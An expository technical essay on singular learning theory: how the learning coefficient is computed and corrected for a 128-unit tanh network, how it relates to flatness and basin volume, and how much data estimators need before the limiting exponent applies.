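The network has 256 weights, and the target is the zero function. Vaintrob observed that if all the outer weights a are zero, the output is zero whatever the inner weights b are. This piece of the optimal set has 128 free directions and codimension 128, so λ is at most half the codimension, or 64. The same holds if all the inner weights are zero. Vaintrob asserted that the extra degeneracy where such pieces meet was too weak to reduce λ, and concluded that λ = 64.

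Gerraty, a PhD candidate at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, objected in the comments that the true value is much smaller. Vaintrob agreed and said that Watanabe had sent the same correction by email. The correct value is about 5.65. Vaintrob's main argument is separate from this correction and concerns how much data it takes before λ becomes visible.

Looking for a larger piece of the optimal set, as we did for matrices, doesn't help here. Functions tanh(bx) with different positive values of b are linearly independent, so the output can be zero only if the contributions cancel among units whose inner weights agree up to sign. A unit with no such partner must have a = 0 or b = 0, which is one condition. A group of g units with matching inner weights must satisfy g conditions: g − 1 for the inner weights to match and one for the outer weights to cancel. Either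 way there is one condition per unit, so every piece of the optimal set has codimension exactly 128 and the count is always 64.

The missing volume comes from parameters with small but nonzero inner weights. To see how much there is, take inputs from a bounded interval and expand each unit as a power series:

tanh(bx) = bx − b³x³/3 + 2b⁵x⁵/15 − ⋯

Only odd powers appear. The coefficient of x^k in the network's output is therefore a constant times the odd moment

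M_k = a1b1^k + ⋯ + ahbh^k,

where h is the number of hidden units. K is at most of order ε if every moment that matters is at most of order √ε. When the inner weights are small, the high moments are tiny automatically, and we only need to constrain the low ones.

The calculation has three steps.

1. Restrict every inner weight to the range from −δ to δ, for some small δ. This keeps a fraction of the prior volume proportional to δ^h.

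2. Choose δ so that the moments from M_(2i+1) upwards need no attention. M_k is at most of order δ^k, so we need δ^(2i+1) = √ε, which means δ = ε^(1/(4i+2)).

3. Constrain the i moments that remain, M1, M3, …, M_(2i−1). For given inner weights, M_k is a linear function of the outer weights with coefficients of order δ^k. Keeping it below √ε confines the outer weights to a slab with a thickness of order √ε/δ^k. The exponents 1 + 3 + ⋯ + (2i−1) add up to i², so all the slabs together keep a fraction of order ε^(i/2)/δ^(i²).

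The product of the two fractions is δ^(h−i²) ε^(i/2). Substituting for δ gives a volume of order ε to the power

(h − i²)/(4i+2) + i/2 = (h + i² + i)/(4i+2).

We can choose i freely. For h = 128 the exponents are as follows.

| Moments constrained, i | Size of inner weights, δ | Volume exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε^(1/2) | 64 |
| 1 | ε^(1/6) | 21.67 |
| 2 | ε^(1/10) | 13.40 |
| 5 | ε^(1/22) | 7.18 |
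| 8 | ε^(1/34) | 5.88 |
| 11 | ε^(1/46) | 5.65 |
| 14 | ε^(1/58) | 5.83 |

The row i = 0 is the original count, with all the inner weights confined to a range of order √ε. Constraining a single moment already reduces the exponent by two thirds. The inner weights can then be as large as ε^(1/6), because in 127 of the 128 directions K rises only as the sixth power. Each further constraint on the outer weights allows the inner weights to be larger still. The trade stops being worthwhile once i² exceeds h, so the best choice is i = ⌊√h⌋, the largest whole number not above √h. For h = 128 this is 11, and

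λ ≤ (128 + 121 + 11)/46 = 5.65.

The argument measures the volume of one family of near-optimal parameters. V(ε) must be at least that large, which proves an upper bound on λ. The argument does not rule out another family with more volume, so it does not prove that λ equals 5.65. Aoyagi and Watanabe proved the equality by resolving the singularity, and their theorem gives the same formula, with i = ⌊√h⌋, for every h. In *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, Watanabe (2026) quotes the theorem next to his own older upper bound of √h/2, which comes from a free-energy version of the volume argument and is 5.66 for 128 units.

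At h = 1, the formula gives (1+1+1)/6 = ½. This matches the learning coefficient of the product model ab, which a single unit behaves like for small weights. When h is a perfect square, the formula reduces to √h/2, so quadrupling the number of hidden units only doubles the learning coefficient.

| Hidden units | Weights | λ by counting | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
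| 16 | 32 | 8 | 2 |
| 128 | 256 | 64 | 5.65 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 512 | 16 |

The value 64 is correct for a different model, in which the inner weights are drawn at random and never trained. That network is a linear regression on 128 fixed functions, so it is a regular model with 128 parameters and λ = 64. Letting the inner weights vary doubles the number of parameters but reduces λ to less than a tenth of that value. Watanabe shows that making the inner weights trainable can never raise the average free energy. The average over their prior comes before the logarithm of the evidence when they are trainable and after it when they are fixed. By Jensen's inequality, the trainable network's free energy is therefore at most the average for the fixed networks, for any data and any number of samples.

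### Budgets and prices

The argument with small inner weights extends to other networks with one hidden layer. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, proves a general upper bound and interprets it as a shopping rule. For a network learning the zero function, it works like this:

- The budget is the number of inner weights.
- Each item for sale is one coefficient of the output's power series, and its price is its degree.
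- We buy the cheapest items first, and may buy a fraction of the last one.
- We may not buy more items than there are outer weights.

The bound on 2λ is the number of terms, taken smallest first and counting a fraction of the last, whose sizes add up to a fixed total. For the tanh network the total is 128 and the sizes are 1, 3, 5 and so on, with one term of each size. The first eleven terms add up to 121. The remaining 7 is 7/23 of the next term, so 2λ is at most 11 + 7/23 ≈ 11.30 and λ is at most about 5.65.

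The rule shows why the activation function matters. With one input and one output, the rule depends on the activation function only through the degrees of the terms in its power series. The function e^x − 1 has terms of every positive degree. Swish, x/(1+e^(−x)), which is common in large networks, has terms of degree 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

| Activation | Prices | Items bought with 128 | Bound on λ |
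|---|---|---|---|
| e^x − 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 15.50 | 7.75 |
| Swish | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | 11.77 | 5.89 |
| tanh | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 11.30 | 5.65 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

For tanh and e^x − 1, the bound matches exact values that Aoyagi had already derived. A linear activation has only one term, so λ stays at ½ however many hidden units there are. A polynomial activation with S terms likewise has λ ≤ S/2 at any width. Gerraty used results by Aoyagi to make a similar point to Vaintrob, that linear networks, linear networks followed by a softmax, and certain ReLU networks all have a λ that does not depend on the width. The slow growth with √h therefore occurs for tanh and similar functions, but not for networks in general.

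Kurumadani also considers targets that are themselves small tanh networks. Some hidden units then reproduce the target and the others are spare. A spare unit can have all its weights at zero, or it can copy the inner weights of a unit that is in use and have an outer weight of zero. For one input and one output, copying gives the smaller bound for up to eight spare units. The two bounds are equal at nine, and zero weights give the smaller bound from ten upwards. A single spare unit adds ½ to 2λ if it copies another unit, and 1 if its weights are zero.

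In general, the shopping rule gives only an upper bound, and the matrix example shows that this bound can be too high. For a product of two d×d matrices, each of the d² items uses 1 unit of a budget of d², so they all fit and the rule gives λ ≤ d²/2. The true value for even d is 3d²/8. Kurumadani's proof covers only one region of the coordinates produced by the blow-ups, where the inner weights satisfy a rank condition. It does not cover the points where the condition fails. For the matrices, these are the points where B has less than full rank, and the largest piece of the optimal set lies there.

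With several inputs, each degree has many monomials and therefore many items at the same price. The bound then grows faster with width, though still more slowly than the width itself. Watanabe considers tanh networks with M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs that learn the zero function, and derives a bound proportional to

H^(M/(M+1)) N^(1/(M+1))

when H is large enough. For one output this grows as √H with one input, as H^(2/3) with two and as H^(3/4) with three. With random fixed inner weights, λ is HN/2, which is proportional to the width.

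The paper's own example does not meet the "large enough" condition. For M = N = 100 and H = 10,000, Watanabe gives a prediction error of about 500,000/n with fixed inner weights and at most about 13,737/n with trained ones. The second figure comes from the large-width formula, which assumes that there are enough inner weights to reach terms of very high degree. The example has one million inner weights. Each linear term uses one of them, and each cubic term uses three. The 10,000 linear terms, one for each pair of an input and an output, leave 990,000 weights, which is enough for 330,000 of the 17 million cubic terms and none of higher degree. The total is 340,000 terms, so λ is at most 170,000. Watanabe's own bound gives the same value when evaluated directly instead of through the large-width formula.

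The figure of 13,737 therefore does not follow from the theorem at this size. The paper's qualitative conclusion still holds in the example, since 170,000 is well below 500,000, but the proven improvement is a factor of about 3, not 36.

### Depth and exact values

The count can also stay the same when adding layers changes λ. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* applies its algorithm for two-parameter polynomials to networks that use the same weights in every layer and raise their inputs to a fixed power. It finds that λ can decrease as layers are added. A one-parameter example shows how. If L linear layers all multiply by the same weight a, the network computes a^L x. For a zero target, K is proportional to a^(2L), so λ = 1/(2L). The optimal set is the single point a = 0 at every depth, so the estimate of λ from its codimension is always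 ½.

Sampling is the only general way to estimate λ in larger models, so researchers need exact values like these to check the samplers against. Finding an exact value for a network as large as Vaintrob's still requires a theorem about that particular family of networks.

### Singular functions and singular parameters

The crossings so far have been in parameter space, but the set of functions that a network can represent may also cross itself or have a sharp point. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, by Giacomo Graziani, proves that λ need not drop there. The networks in the note have activation functions that are powers, so their output is a polynomial in both the inputs and the weights.

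A curve in the plane shows the distinction. Suppose the data are normally distributed points in the plane and the model's mean must lie on the curve (t²−1, t³−t), which crosses itself at the origin, at t = 1 and t = −1. If the true mean is the origin, K has two separate minima and rises quadratically near each, so λ is ½, as it is for any other true mean on the curve. The two branches meet in the space of distributions, but their parameters near the crossing are far apart, so the volume near one minimum does not depend on K near the other.

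If the mean lies on the curve (t², t³), which has a cusp at the origin, then K there is proportional to t⁴ + t⁶, and λ drops to ¼. Both coordinates have zero derivative at t = 0, so a range of parameters near 0 gives almost the same distribution.

Graziani's theorem makes the same distinction for polynomial networks. Let d be the number of weights minus the number of directions that the network's symmetries leave free. The theorem covers functions that only non-degenerate settings of the weights can produce, meaning settings from which no unit can be removed. If the first derivatives of the network's output have rank d at every setting that produces the target function, then λ = d/2 and m = 1, even if the function is a singular point of the set of representable functions. Graziani gives an example with d = 8 where three separate families of weights produce such a function, and λ is 4, the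 same as at an ordinary point. If the rank falls to r < d at one of these settings inside the parameter region, then λ is at most (d+r)/4, which is less than d/2. For the curve with a cusp, d = 1 and r = 0, so the bound is ¼, which is the exact value of λ.

λ can drop even when the set of representable functions is smooth. In Graziani's example, a network with two weights, a and b, computes b·a^r·x^r for a fixed power r of at least 2. The functions it can represent form a straight line, so every one of them is a smooth point. λ is ½ at any nonzero target, but 1/(2r) at the zero function, where K is proportional to b²a^(2r).

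## Does a smaller learning coefficient mean a bigger or flatter basin?

A smaller learning coefficient means a larger volume in the limit of small tolerances, which is the qualification Lau and colleagues add when they write that a lower λ means more volume. In the volume law V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ, the exponent determines which volume is larger once ε is small enough, but at any fixed tolerance the constant c can matter far more. Graziani's two-weight network, for example, has λ = ½ at any nonzero target and 1/(2r) at the zero function, so the zero function has more volume in the limit but not necessarily at a given tolerance.

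### Exponent, constant and volume

For the losses K = w² and K = (w/b)⁴, where b is a small positive number, the intervals where K ≤ ε have lengths 2√ε and 2bε^(1/4). The exponents of ε are the values of λ, ½ for the first loss and ¼ for the second. The second loss has the smaller λ, but its interval is longer only when ε is below b⁴, which is 10⁻⁴ for b = 0.1 and 10⁻⁸ for b = 0.01.

| Tolerance ε | K = w² | K = (w/0.1)⁴ | K = (w/0.01)⁴ |
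|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.2 | 0.063 | 0.0063 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.000002 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |

At ε = 10⁻⁴, the loss with b = 0.01 has half the learning coefficient of w² and a tenth of its volume.

The constant has even more influence in high dimensions, because widths multiply. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that doubling a basin's width along each of N parameters multiplies its volume by 2^N. If one basin has a λ lower by 1 than another's but a constant smaller by a factor of 2^N, it has the larger volume only when ε is below 2^(−N). That threshold is about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 parameters and about 10^(−301,030) for a million. Vaintrob similarly argues in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that the "thicknesses" of a network's many free directions multiply together and can easily outweigh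 the singularity.

*From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for sampling methods, illustrates that even bowls with the same λ can differ greatly in size. At every tolerance, the near-optimal interval of K = w² is a thousand times longer than that of K = 10⁶w².

In a regular model, c is proportional to 1/√(det H), where H is the Hessian, so some researchers have used log det H to measure flatness. At a singular minimum, det H is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so this measure rates all singular minima as infinitely flat. For example, it gives w⁴ and (w/0.01)⁴ the same value, even though their near-optimal intervals differ in length by a factor of 100.

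### What a change of coordinates can alter

Because λ does not depend on c, it also stays the same under a smooth change of coordinates, whereas V(ε) can change at any tolerance. A smooth map can stretch the region around one minimum and leave the region around another unchanged. For any tolerance, we can choose a stretch that reverses the order of two basins by volume.

If a Bayesian carries the prior over to the new coordinates, the volume stays the same, because the prior probability of a set of models does not depend on how we label them. The volume changes only if we measure plain length in the new coordinates or choose a new uniform prior there. So which basin is bigger always depends on a prior. λ is the same for every prior whose density is positive and bounded near the minimum, but only because it leaves out everything that differs between such priors.

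This problem came up in deep learning before the local learning coefficient existed. A popular hypothesis, dating back to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, held that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that most definitions of flatness give different values for the same function. They mainly used the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, applied to whole layers at once.

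The loss K = (ab − 1)² has the same symmetry. Every point (a, 1/a) is a minimum and gives the same predictions, but the Hessian's one nonzero eigenvalue there is 2(a² + 1/a²), which is 4 at a = 1, about 200 at a = 10 and about 20,000 at a = 100. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue as large as we like at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero.

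Volume is no better as a measure of flatness if the parameters can range over the whole space. For small ε, the near-optimal strip around the hyperbola ab = 1 has an area of about 1.39√ε between a = 1 and a = 2, and the same area each time a doubles after that, so its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite at every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network whose layers are both nonzero, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure. Singular learning theory restricts the parameters to a bounded region, which keeps the volume finite. λ is ½ at every point of the hyperbola, since rescaling is a smooth, invertible map.

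Dinh and colleagues also allow more general reparametrisations, and one of their families shows where the invariance of λ ends. Let x be the distance from a minimum with K = x², with a sign for the side, and define a new parameter

η = x(x² + s)^p, with s ≥ 0 and p > −½.

With p = −¼ and s = 10⁻⁸, the curvature at the minimum falls by a factor of 10,000, but λ is still ½. With s = 0, the loss becomes η⁴ and λ drops to ¼. The map from x to η is one-to-one in both cases, but at s = 0 its slope at the minimum is infinite, so it stretches lengths near the minimum by an unbounded factor.

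### What "flat" can still mean

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes minima with a smaller local coefficient as "flatter, in a higher-order sense". This is exactly right for a single parameter. If K = w^(2k), then λ = 1/(2k), so a smaller λ means that more derivatives vanish at the minimum.

With several parameters, λ also depends on how many directions leave K constant. In a model with three parameters, K = w1⁴ + w2⁴ + w3⁴ has no curvature in any direction at its minimum, and λ = ¾. K = w1² is curved in one direction and constant in the other two, and λ = ½. The first minimum is flatter as measured by the largest curvature, but its λ is higher.

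Other researchers still use curvature but look for measures that don't change when the parameters are rescaled. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures sharpness relative to the Fisher information. The simplest such measure is the trace of G⁻¹H, where G is the Fisher matrix and H is the Hessian of the loss. But when the model at the minimum matches the true distribution, G equals H if the minimum is regular, so the trace is just d, the number of parameters. If the minimum is singular, G has no inverse, so the trace is undefined.

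*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses the normalised eigenvalues of each layer's Hessian. Rescaling a ReLU layer multiplies all of that layer's eigenvalues by the same factor. Normalisation removes this factor, but it protects against only this one symmetry. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats scale invariance as desirable but not sufficient, because the weights of a large network can change in many other ways without changing its output.

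### Measuring the volume directly

If basin size matters, we can try to measure it. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the probability that randomly initialised weights land near a given trained network. They count a point as near if a cost function stays within a tolerance ε along the straight line to it from the trained weights. The region formed by these points is called a star domain. The cost function is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained network's predictions and those of the altered network, averaged over a set of inputs. The initialisation distribution takes the place of the prior, so the measured volume is always finite.

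The basic method, which Scherlis and Belrose adapted from earlier work, has three steps.

1. Pick a random direction in the n-dimensional space of weights.
2. Find the distance r at which the cost reaches ε, by binary search.
3. Average r^n over many directions and multiply by the volume of the unit ball.

(This is for plain volume. With a Gaussian prior, an integral along each line replaces r^n.)

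The average is correct in principle, but rare directions dominate it. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with 500 half-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 0.01. A ball of the same volume would have radius 0.1. Almost every random direction has a large component along the short axes, so a ray from the center in that direction leaves the ellipsoid at a distance of about 0.014. A volume estimate based on these typical directions is too small by about 850 orders of magnitude.

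Large overestimates are unlikely, because by Markov's inequality the chance that the estimate exceeds the true volume by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the estimate as a lower bound, and raise it by sampling more often in directions that seem flat and correcting for the bias. For large networks, they judge flatness from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps.

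For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a probability of about 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸) at a tolerance of 0.01 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of divergence. They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each, one trained normally and the other also trained to do badly on a separate "poison" set. The poisoned network ended with the smaller volume, although it had the larger one for much of training, until around 30,000 steps.

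The volume for Pythia followed roughly a power law in the tolerance, with exponent n/2, as in a regular model. If we assume this law holds, the factor ε^(n/2) accounts for about 31 million of the 360 million zeros at ε = 0.01. The constant factor accounts for the rest, though some of those zeros may arise because the estimator underestimates the volume.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the exponent is n/2, and not something lower, because of their cost function or their Gaussian prior. But the sampling method would produce n/2 by itself. The loss K = (ab − 1)² shows why, starting from the point (1,1):

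- The whole near-optimal strip in a bounded region has an area of order √ε, so the exponent is ½.
- The strip curves, and a straight line along its tangent leaves it after a distance of order ε^(1/4). The star domain therefore has an area of order only ε^(3/4).
- Along almost any single line through (1,1), K rises quadratically, so r is proportional to √ε and r² to ε. An estimate from a fixed set of random directions has exponent 1, which is n/2.

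The last argument works in any dimension. If the Hessian has even one positive eigenvalue, a random direction almost certainly has some component along it, so r^n is proportional to ε^(n/2) for small enough ε, whatever λ is. The measured slope is therefore not evidence that the network is regular.

Scherlis and Belrose give four reasons for preferring volume to the local learning coefficient. They want to know V(ε) itself at every tolerance, while λ describes only its rate of change in the limit. They also want to compare largely unrelated networks, and to study networks far from any minimum of the loss, which is possible because the divergence from a network to itself is always zero. Finally, their method needs only a few samples. The first two reasons are strong, since λ omits the constant. However, the measured volume depends on the initialisation distribution and on the shape of the region.

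A basin's volume can also depend on how the weights are scaled. Dinh and colleagues calculate that multiplying one layer's n1 weights by α and dividing another layer's n2 weights by α multiplies the plain volume by α^(n1−n2). If the first layer has 1,000 more weights than the second, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies the volume by about 10³⁰¹ without changing the function.

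Basin size also depends on the training data. Fan and colleagues measured basins along 500 random directions, counting weights as near-optimal if the training loss was below 0.1. They compared networks trained on a small part of the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 with networks trained on more of the data. The networks trained on less data had larger basins when both were measured by the loss on the small part, but they were much less accurate on new images.

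### When the local coefficient exists

The local learning coefficient is defined only at a local minimum w*, and the local free-energy formula also assumes that no other minimiser in the ball around w* is more degenerate. For example, the loss K = w1²w2⁴ rises quadratically across the line w1 = 0 at w* = (0, 0.5), so the local coefficient there is ½. A ball of radius 0.4 around w* gives this value. A ball of radius 0.6 violates the assumption because it includes part of the line w2 = 0, where the coefficient is ¼, and the volume of the region in the ball with loss below ε shrinks like ε^(1/4). For an analytic loss, a small enough ball always satisfies the assumption.

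In practice, Lau and colleagues replace the ball around w* with a penalty of (γ/2)|w − w*|², which pulls the sampler back towards w*. They conjecture that this gives the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ. Their estimate is proportional to the average loss of the sampled weights minus the loss at w*. We usually don't know that training has stopped at a minimum, and if the sampler reaches weights with lower loss than w*, the estimate can be negative, even though a learning coefficient never is.

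### Saddles

The problem becomes unavoidable at a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Networks trained from small initial weights can spend long periods near saddles, and Levine asks what should replace the local coefficient there. The smallest example is a linear network with two weights and loss L = ½(ab − 1)². Near the origin, L is approximately ½ − ab, so every nearby point where a and b have the same sign has a lower loss than the origin. These points fill half of any small disc around the origin, so the volume of parameters in the disc with L at most L(0) + ε never falls below half the disc's area, however small ε is.

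Levine suggests a two-sided exponent as one candidate, based on the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) already writes the local volume with an absolute value, |K(w) − K(w*)| < t, but only on a neighbourhood where K(w) ≥ K(w*), so the absolute value has no effect. Levine's proposal drops that restriction.

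Levine wants to use the new quantity to test the conjecture that a deep linear network's complexity rises in steps during training, as the network moves from saddle to saddle and its loss falls in steps. In the two-weight network, however, the two-sided exponent falls as the network learns. Near the origin, the condition is approximately |ab| ≤ ε, which gives an area of order ε log(1/ε) and an exponent of 1. At the minimum where training ends, the exponent is ½.

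A related problem in larger networks is that the exponent at a saddle is at most 1, however many parameters the network has. Around any saddle there are points with higher loss and points with lower loss, and every path between them crosses the band of points whose loss is within ε of the saddle's. Because the slope of the loss is bounded, each path spends a length at least proportional to ε inside the band. The band's volume is therefore also at least proportional to ε, which limits the exponent to 1. Because of this limit, a quantity that rises with each newly learned part of the target would need a different definition.

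## How much data does it take before the exponent governs?

The learning coefficient λ describes the volume V(ε) in the limit of small tolerances, and a finite dataset always stops short of that limit. At any one tolerance we can still read off a local exponent,

s(ε) = d log V / d log ε,

which is the slope at a scale. If s = 0.4 at some tolerance, then shrinking that tolerance by 1% shrinks the volume by about 0.4%. For an exact power law, s equals λ everywhere. For most losses s(ε) only drifts towards λ, and for some it gets close only at tolerances that no realistic dataset could resolve.

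### The slope that estimators measure

The free energy has a slope of its own. Let Z(t) = ∫ e^(−tK(w)) φ(w) dw, where t plays the part of the sample size. Differentiating gives

−d log Z / d log t = t · E_t[K],

where E_t is the average over parameters with density proportional to e^(−tK(w)) φ(w). To find this slope, we don't need to measure any volume. We can sample parameters, average their excess loss and multiply by t.

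Since Z(t) = ∫ e^(−u) V(u/t) du, the free-energy slope is a weighted average of s(ε) over the tolerances ε = u/t, with weights e^(−u) V(u/t). If V is close to a power law, the weight peaks at ε = λ/t, so the free-energy slope is a slightly smoothed version of s(ε) near that tolerance.

Practical estimates of the local learning coefficient are slopes of this second kind, taken at a single value of t. The estimator of Lau and colleagues is nβ times the gap between the average loss of the sampled weights and the loss at w*, so t = nβ. With their choice of β = 1/log n, a million samples give t ≈ 72,000. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, note that researchers often use other values of β because the sampler works better with them. Each β gives a different estimate for the same network, except where the power law holds.

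The penalty (γ/2)|w − w*|² that keeps the sampler near w* also affects the result. In a direction where K = ½hw², the estimator returns

½ · th/(th + γ)

instead of ½. A direction with curvature h far below γ/t adds almost nothing to the estimate, although it adds a full ½ to λ.

### Two slow approaches to the limit

For the cross K = a²b² on the square [−1,1]², the exact area 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε) gives

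s(ε) = ½ − 1/(2 + log 1/ε).

The second example, K = w⁴ + 0.01w², has a single minimum with positive curvature, so λ = ½. If u is the value of w² at the edge of the near-optimal interval, then s = (u + 0.01)/(4u + 0.02), which is close to ¼ when u is much larger than 0.01 and close to ½ when it is much smaller.

| Tolerance ε | Slope for a²b² | Slope for w⁴ + 0.01w² |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.35 | 0.26 |
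| 10⁻³ | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Both losses have λ = ½. For the cross, the logarithm in the volume law keeps the slope s below ½, and its effect fades so slowly that s comes within 0.01 of ½ only when ε is below about 3×10⁻⁴³. The free-energy slope also approaches ½ slowly from below. At t = 72,000, which corresponds to a million data points, it is 0.42, so even a perfect sampler would underestimate λ by about 15%.

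For the second loss, the slope changes quickly once ε falls below about 10⁻⁴, where the quadratic term begins to dominate. When |w| is well above 0.1, the quartic term dominates and the slope is near ¼. If we replace 0.01 with a smaller coefficient η, the change happens at a tolerance of about η². With η = 10⁻⁶, the slope stays near ¼ until ε is around 10⁻¹².

In this example, λ equals ½ for every positive η and jumps to ¼ at η = 0, while the slope at any fixed tolerance varies smoothly with η. When η is positive, a researcher who measured a slope of ¼ at a tolerance of 0.01 would have the wrong λ, but that slope would still correctly describe how a Bayesian learner behaves with the corresponding amount of data.

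The slope can also approach λ from above. If a model has one basin shaped like w² and another shaped like (w/0.1)⁴, the second has more volume once ε is small enough, so the combined slope falls towards ¼.

### Vaintrob's argument from Hermite modes

The small examples don't show whether the changeover matters for networks. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob argues that it matters a great deal, using the example of the tanh network with 128 hidden units that learns the zero function. Vaintrob accepts that the free energy of a low-loss basin controls Bayesian generalisation, and that the usual estimators measure something real at a finite scale, but objects to calling the measured number a learning coefficient, as if it described a singularity.

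The inputs in this example follow a standard normal distribution, so we can write the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, one for each degree k, which are mutually orthogonal under that distribution. Vaintrob calls the terms of this expansion modes. Only odd modes appear, because tanh is odd. The loss is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients.

Vaintrob computed the squared coefficients for random networks with inner weights between −1 and 1, and found that they fall off very quickly, following the law that theory predicts from the poles of tanh in the complex plane. The nearest pole is π/2 from the real line, which makes the squared coefficient of mode k shrink roughly like e^(−π√k). With n samples, a learner can't detect a mode whose contribution to the loss is far below 1/n. Ignoring constants, it can detect the modes with π√k < log n.

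The number of visible modes limits the slope. With the inner weights fixed, the loss is exactly quadratic in the outer weights, so each visible mode can add at most about ½ to the slope. At n = 10⁶, only modes with k < 19.3 are visible. These are the ten odd modes from 1 to 19, so the slope is at most about 5.

Vaintrob conjectured that the slope grows like (log n)² because the number of visible modes does, but did not prove that the modes act independently enough for this. The free energy would then grow like (log n)³ over this range, rather than like log n as in the limiting theory. Vaintrob ran a sampling experiment at a series of temperatures, and the measured slopes did grow roughly like (log n)². The post describes sampling at low temperatures as "a notoriously finicky process", so the measurements may be off.

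### What survives the correction

Vaintrob compared these slopes with a limit of 64, but the true limit is about 5.65. By the mode count, a slope of 64 requires 128 visible odd modes, the last of which has k = 255 and needs about 6×10²¹ samples. A slope of 5.65 requires only eleven or twelve modes, which become visible at around three million samples. So the mode argument alone now implies only that the limit can't be seen with fewer than a few million samples.

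The correction also changes how much of the network's simplicity the singularity explains. A regular model with 256 parameters has λ = 128. The singularity lowers this to 5.65, and finite-data effects account for any remaining gap below that. If the singularity lowered λ only to 64, nearly all of the network's simplicity at realistic sample sizes would come from something else.

However, the mode count gives only an upper bound on the slope, so the slope may still be below 5.65 when twelve modes are visible. The volume calculation behind 5.65 suggests that the power law sets in much later. It confines the inner weights to a range of size δ = ε^(1/46) and keeps only the leading power of δ in each term, which requires δ to be small. At ε = 10⁻⁶, δ is still 0.74. It falls to 0.5 only when ε is near 10⁻¹⁴, and to 0.1 when ε is 10⁻⁴⁶.

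The threshold δ = 0.5 is a rough estimate of where the approximation starts to be reasonable, and no theorem shows that the slope settles there. With the tolerance at λ/n, it corresponds to about 4×10¹⁴ samples. Watanabe's proof of the slightly weaker bound √H/2, where H is the number of hidden units, gives a similar figure. It confines the inner weights to a range of n^(−1/(4√H)), which for 128 units falls to 0.5 at about 4×10¹³ samples.

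The same estimate for other widths, with δ = ε^(1/(4i+2)) and i the whole-number part of √H, gives the following.

| Hidden units | λ | Tolerance at which δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 2 | 4×10⁻⁶ |
| 128 | 5.65 | 1.4×10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1,024 | 16 | 7×10⁻⁴⁰ |

The amount of data needed therefore grows exponentially in the square root of the width. Vaintrob's estimate, roughly exponential in model size, was too pessimistic, but reaching the limit for a network with a thousand hidden units would still take far more data than is practical. Watanabe's theorem assumes that n is much larger than H, and these figures are a rough indication of how much larger n must be before the leading term describes the free energy.

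### Replies

Gerraty, who had pointed out the error in λ, was inclined to accept that reaching the limit takes a very large amount of data in this example, but objected to generalising from it. The argument depends on λ growing with the width, which doesn't happen in linear networks. A linear network with one input and one output has only one mode at any width. With 128 hidden units, inputs of variance 1 and standard normal priors on all the weights, its free-energy slope at t = 1 is already about 0.496, close to λ = ½. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks.

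Another commenter distinguished two limits that are both called "infinite data". One replaces the sample loss with its average over all possible data, which gives K. The other sends n to infinity in the free energy, which makes the learner sensitive to ever smaller values of K. Vaintrob uses the first limit throughout, computing the population loss almost exactly by numerical integration, but questions whether the second limit describes learning at realistic values of n.

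A commenter also suggested that Chen and Murfet had already dealt with the problem, since their paper is about modes too. Their modes are patterns in the data, such as two tokens that occur only together. They rank them by strength and compare the true distribution with a simplified one that leaves out the weak patterns. Suppose that, wherever the sampler goes, this simplification changes the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss by less than B. Chen and Murfet prove that the estimates of the local coefficient under the two distributions then differ, with high probability, by little more than a multiple of A, plus 2nβB.

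The second term shows how strong a pattern must be to affect the estimate. If leaving the pattern out changes the loss by much less than 1/(nβ) and hardly changes the gradient, the estimate barely changes. Raising β makes the estimate sensitive to weaker patterns, which is why Chen and Murfet call the inverse temperature a "resolution dial".

The theorem applies only when nβM is less than γ, where M bounds how fast the gradient of the loss can change. This means the pull back towards w* has to be stronger than the curvature of the loss in every direction. In a quadratic bowl, each direction would then add less than ¼ to the estimate, although it adds ½ to λ. The condition is restrictive. Lau and colleagues recommend values of γ between 1 and 10, and even with γ = 10, M would have to be below 0.00014 when nβ = 72,000. Weak patterns may well have no effect on the estimate more generally, but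 the proof doesn't cover samplers with a weak pull and a steep loss.

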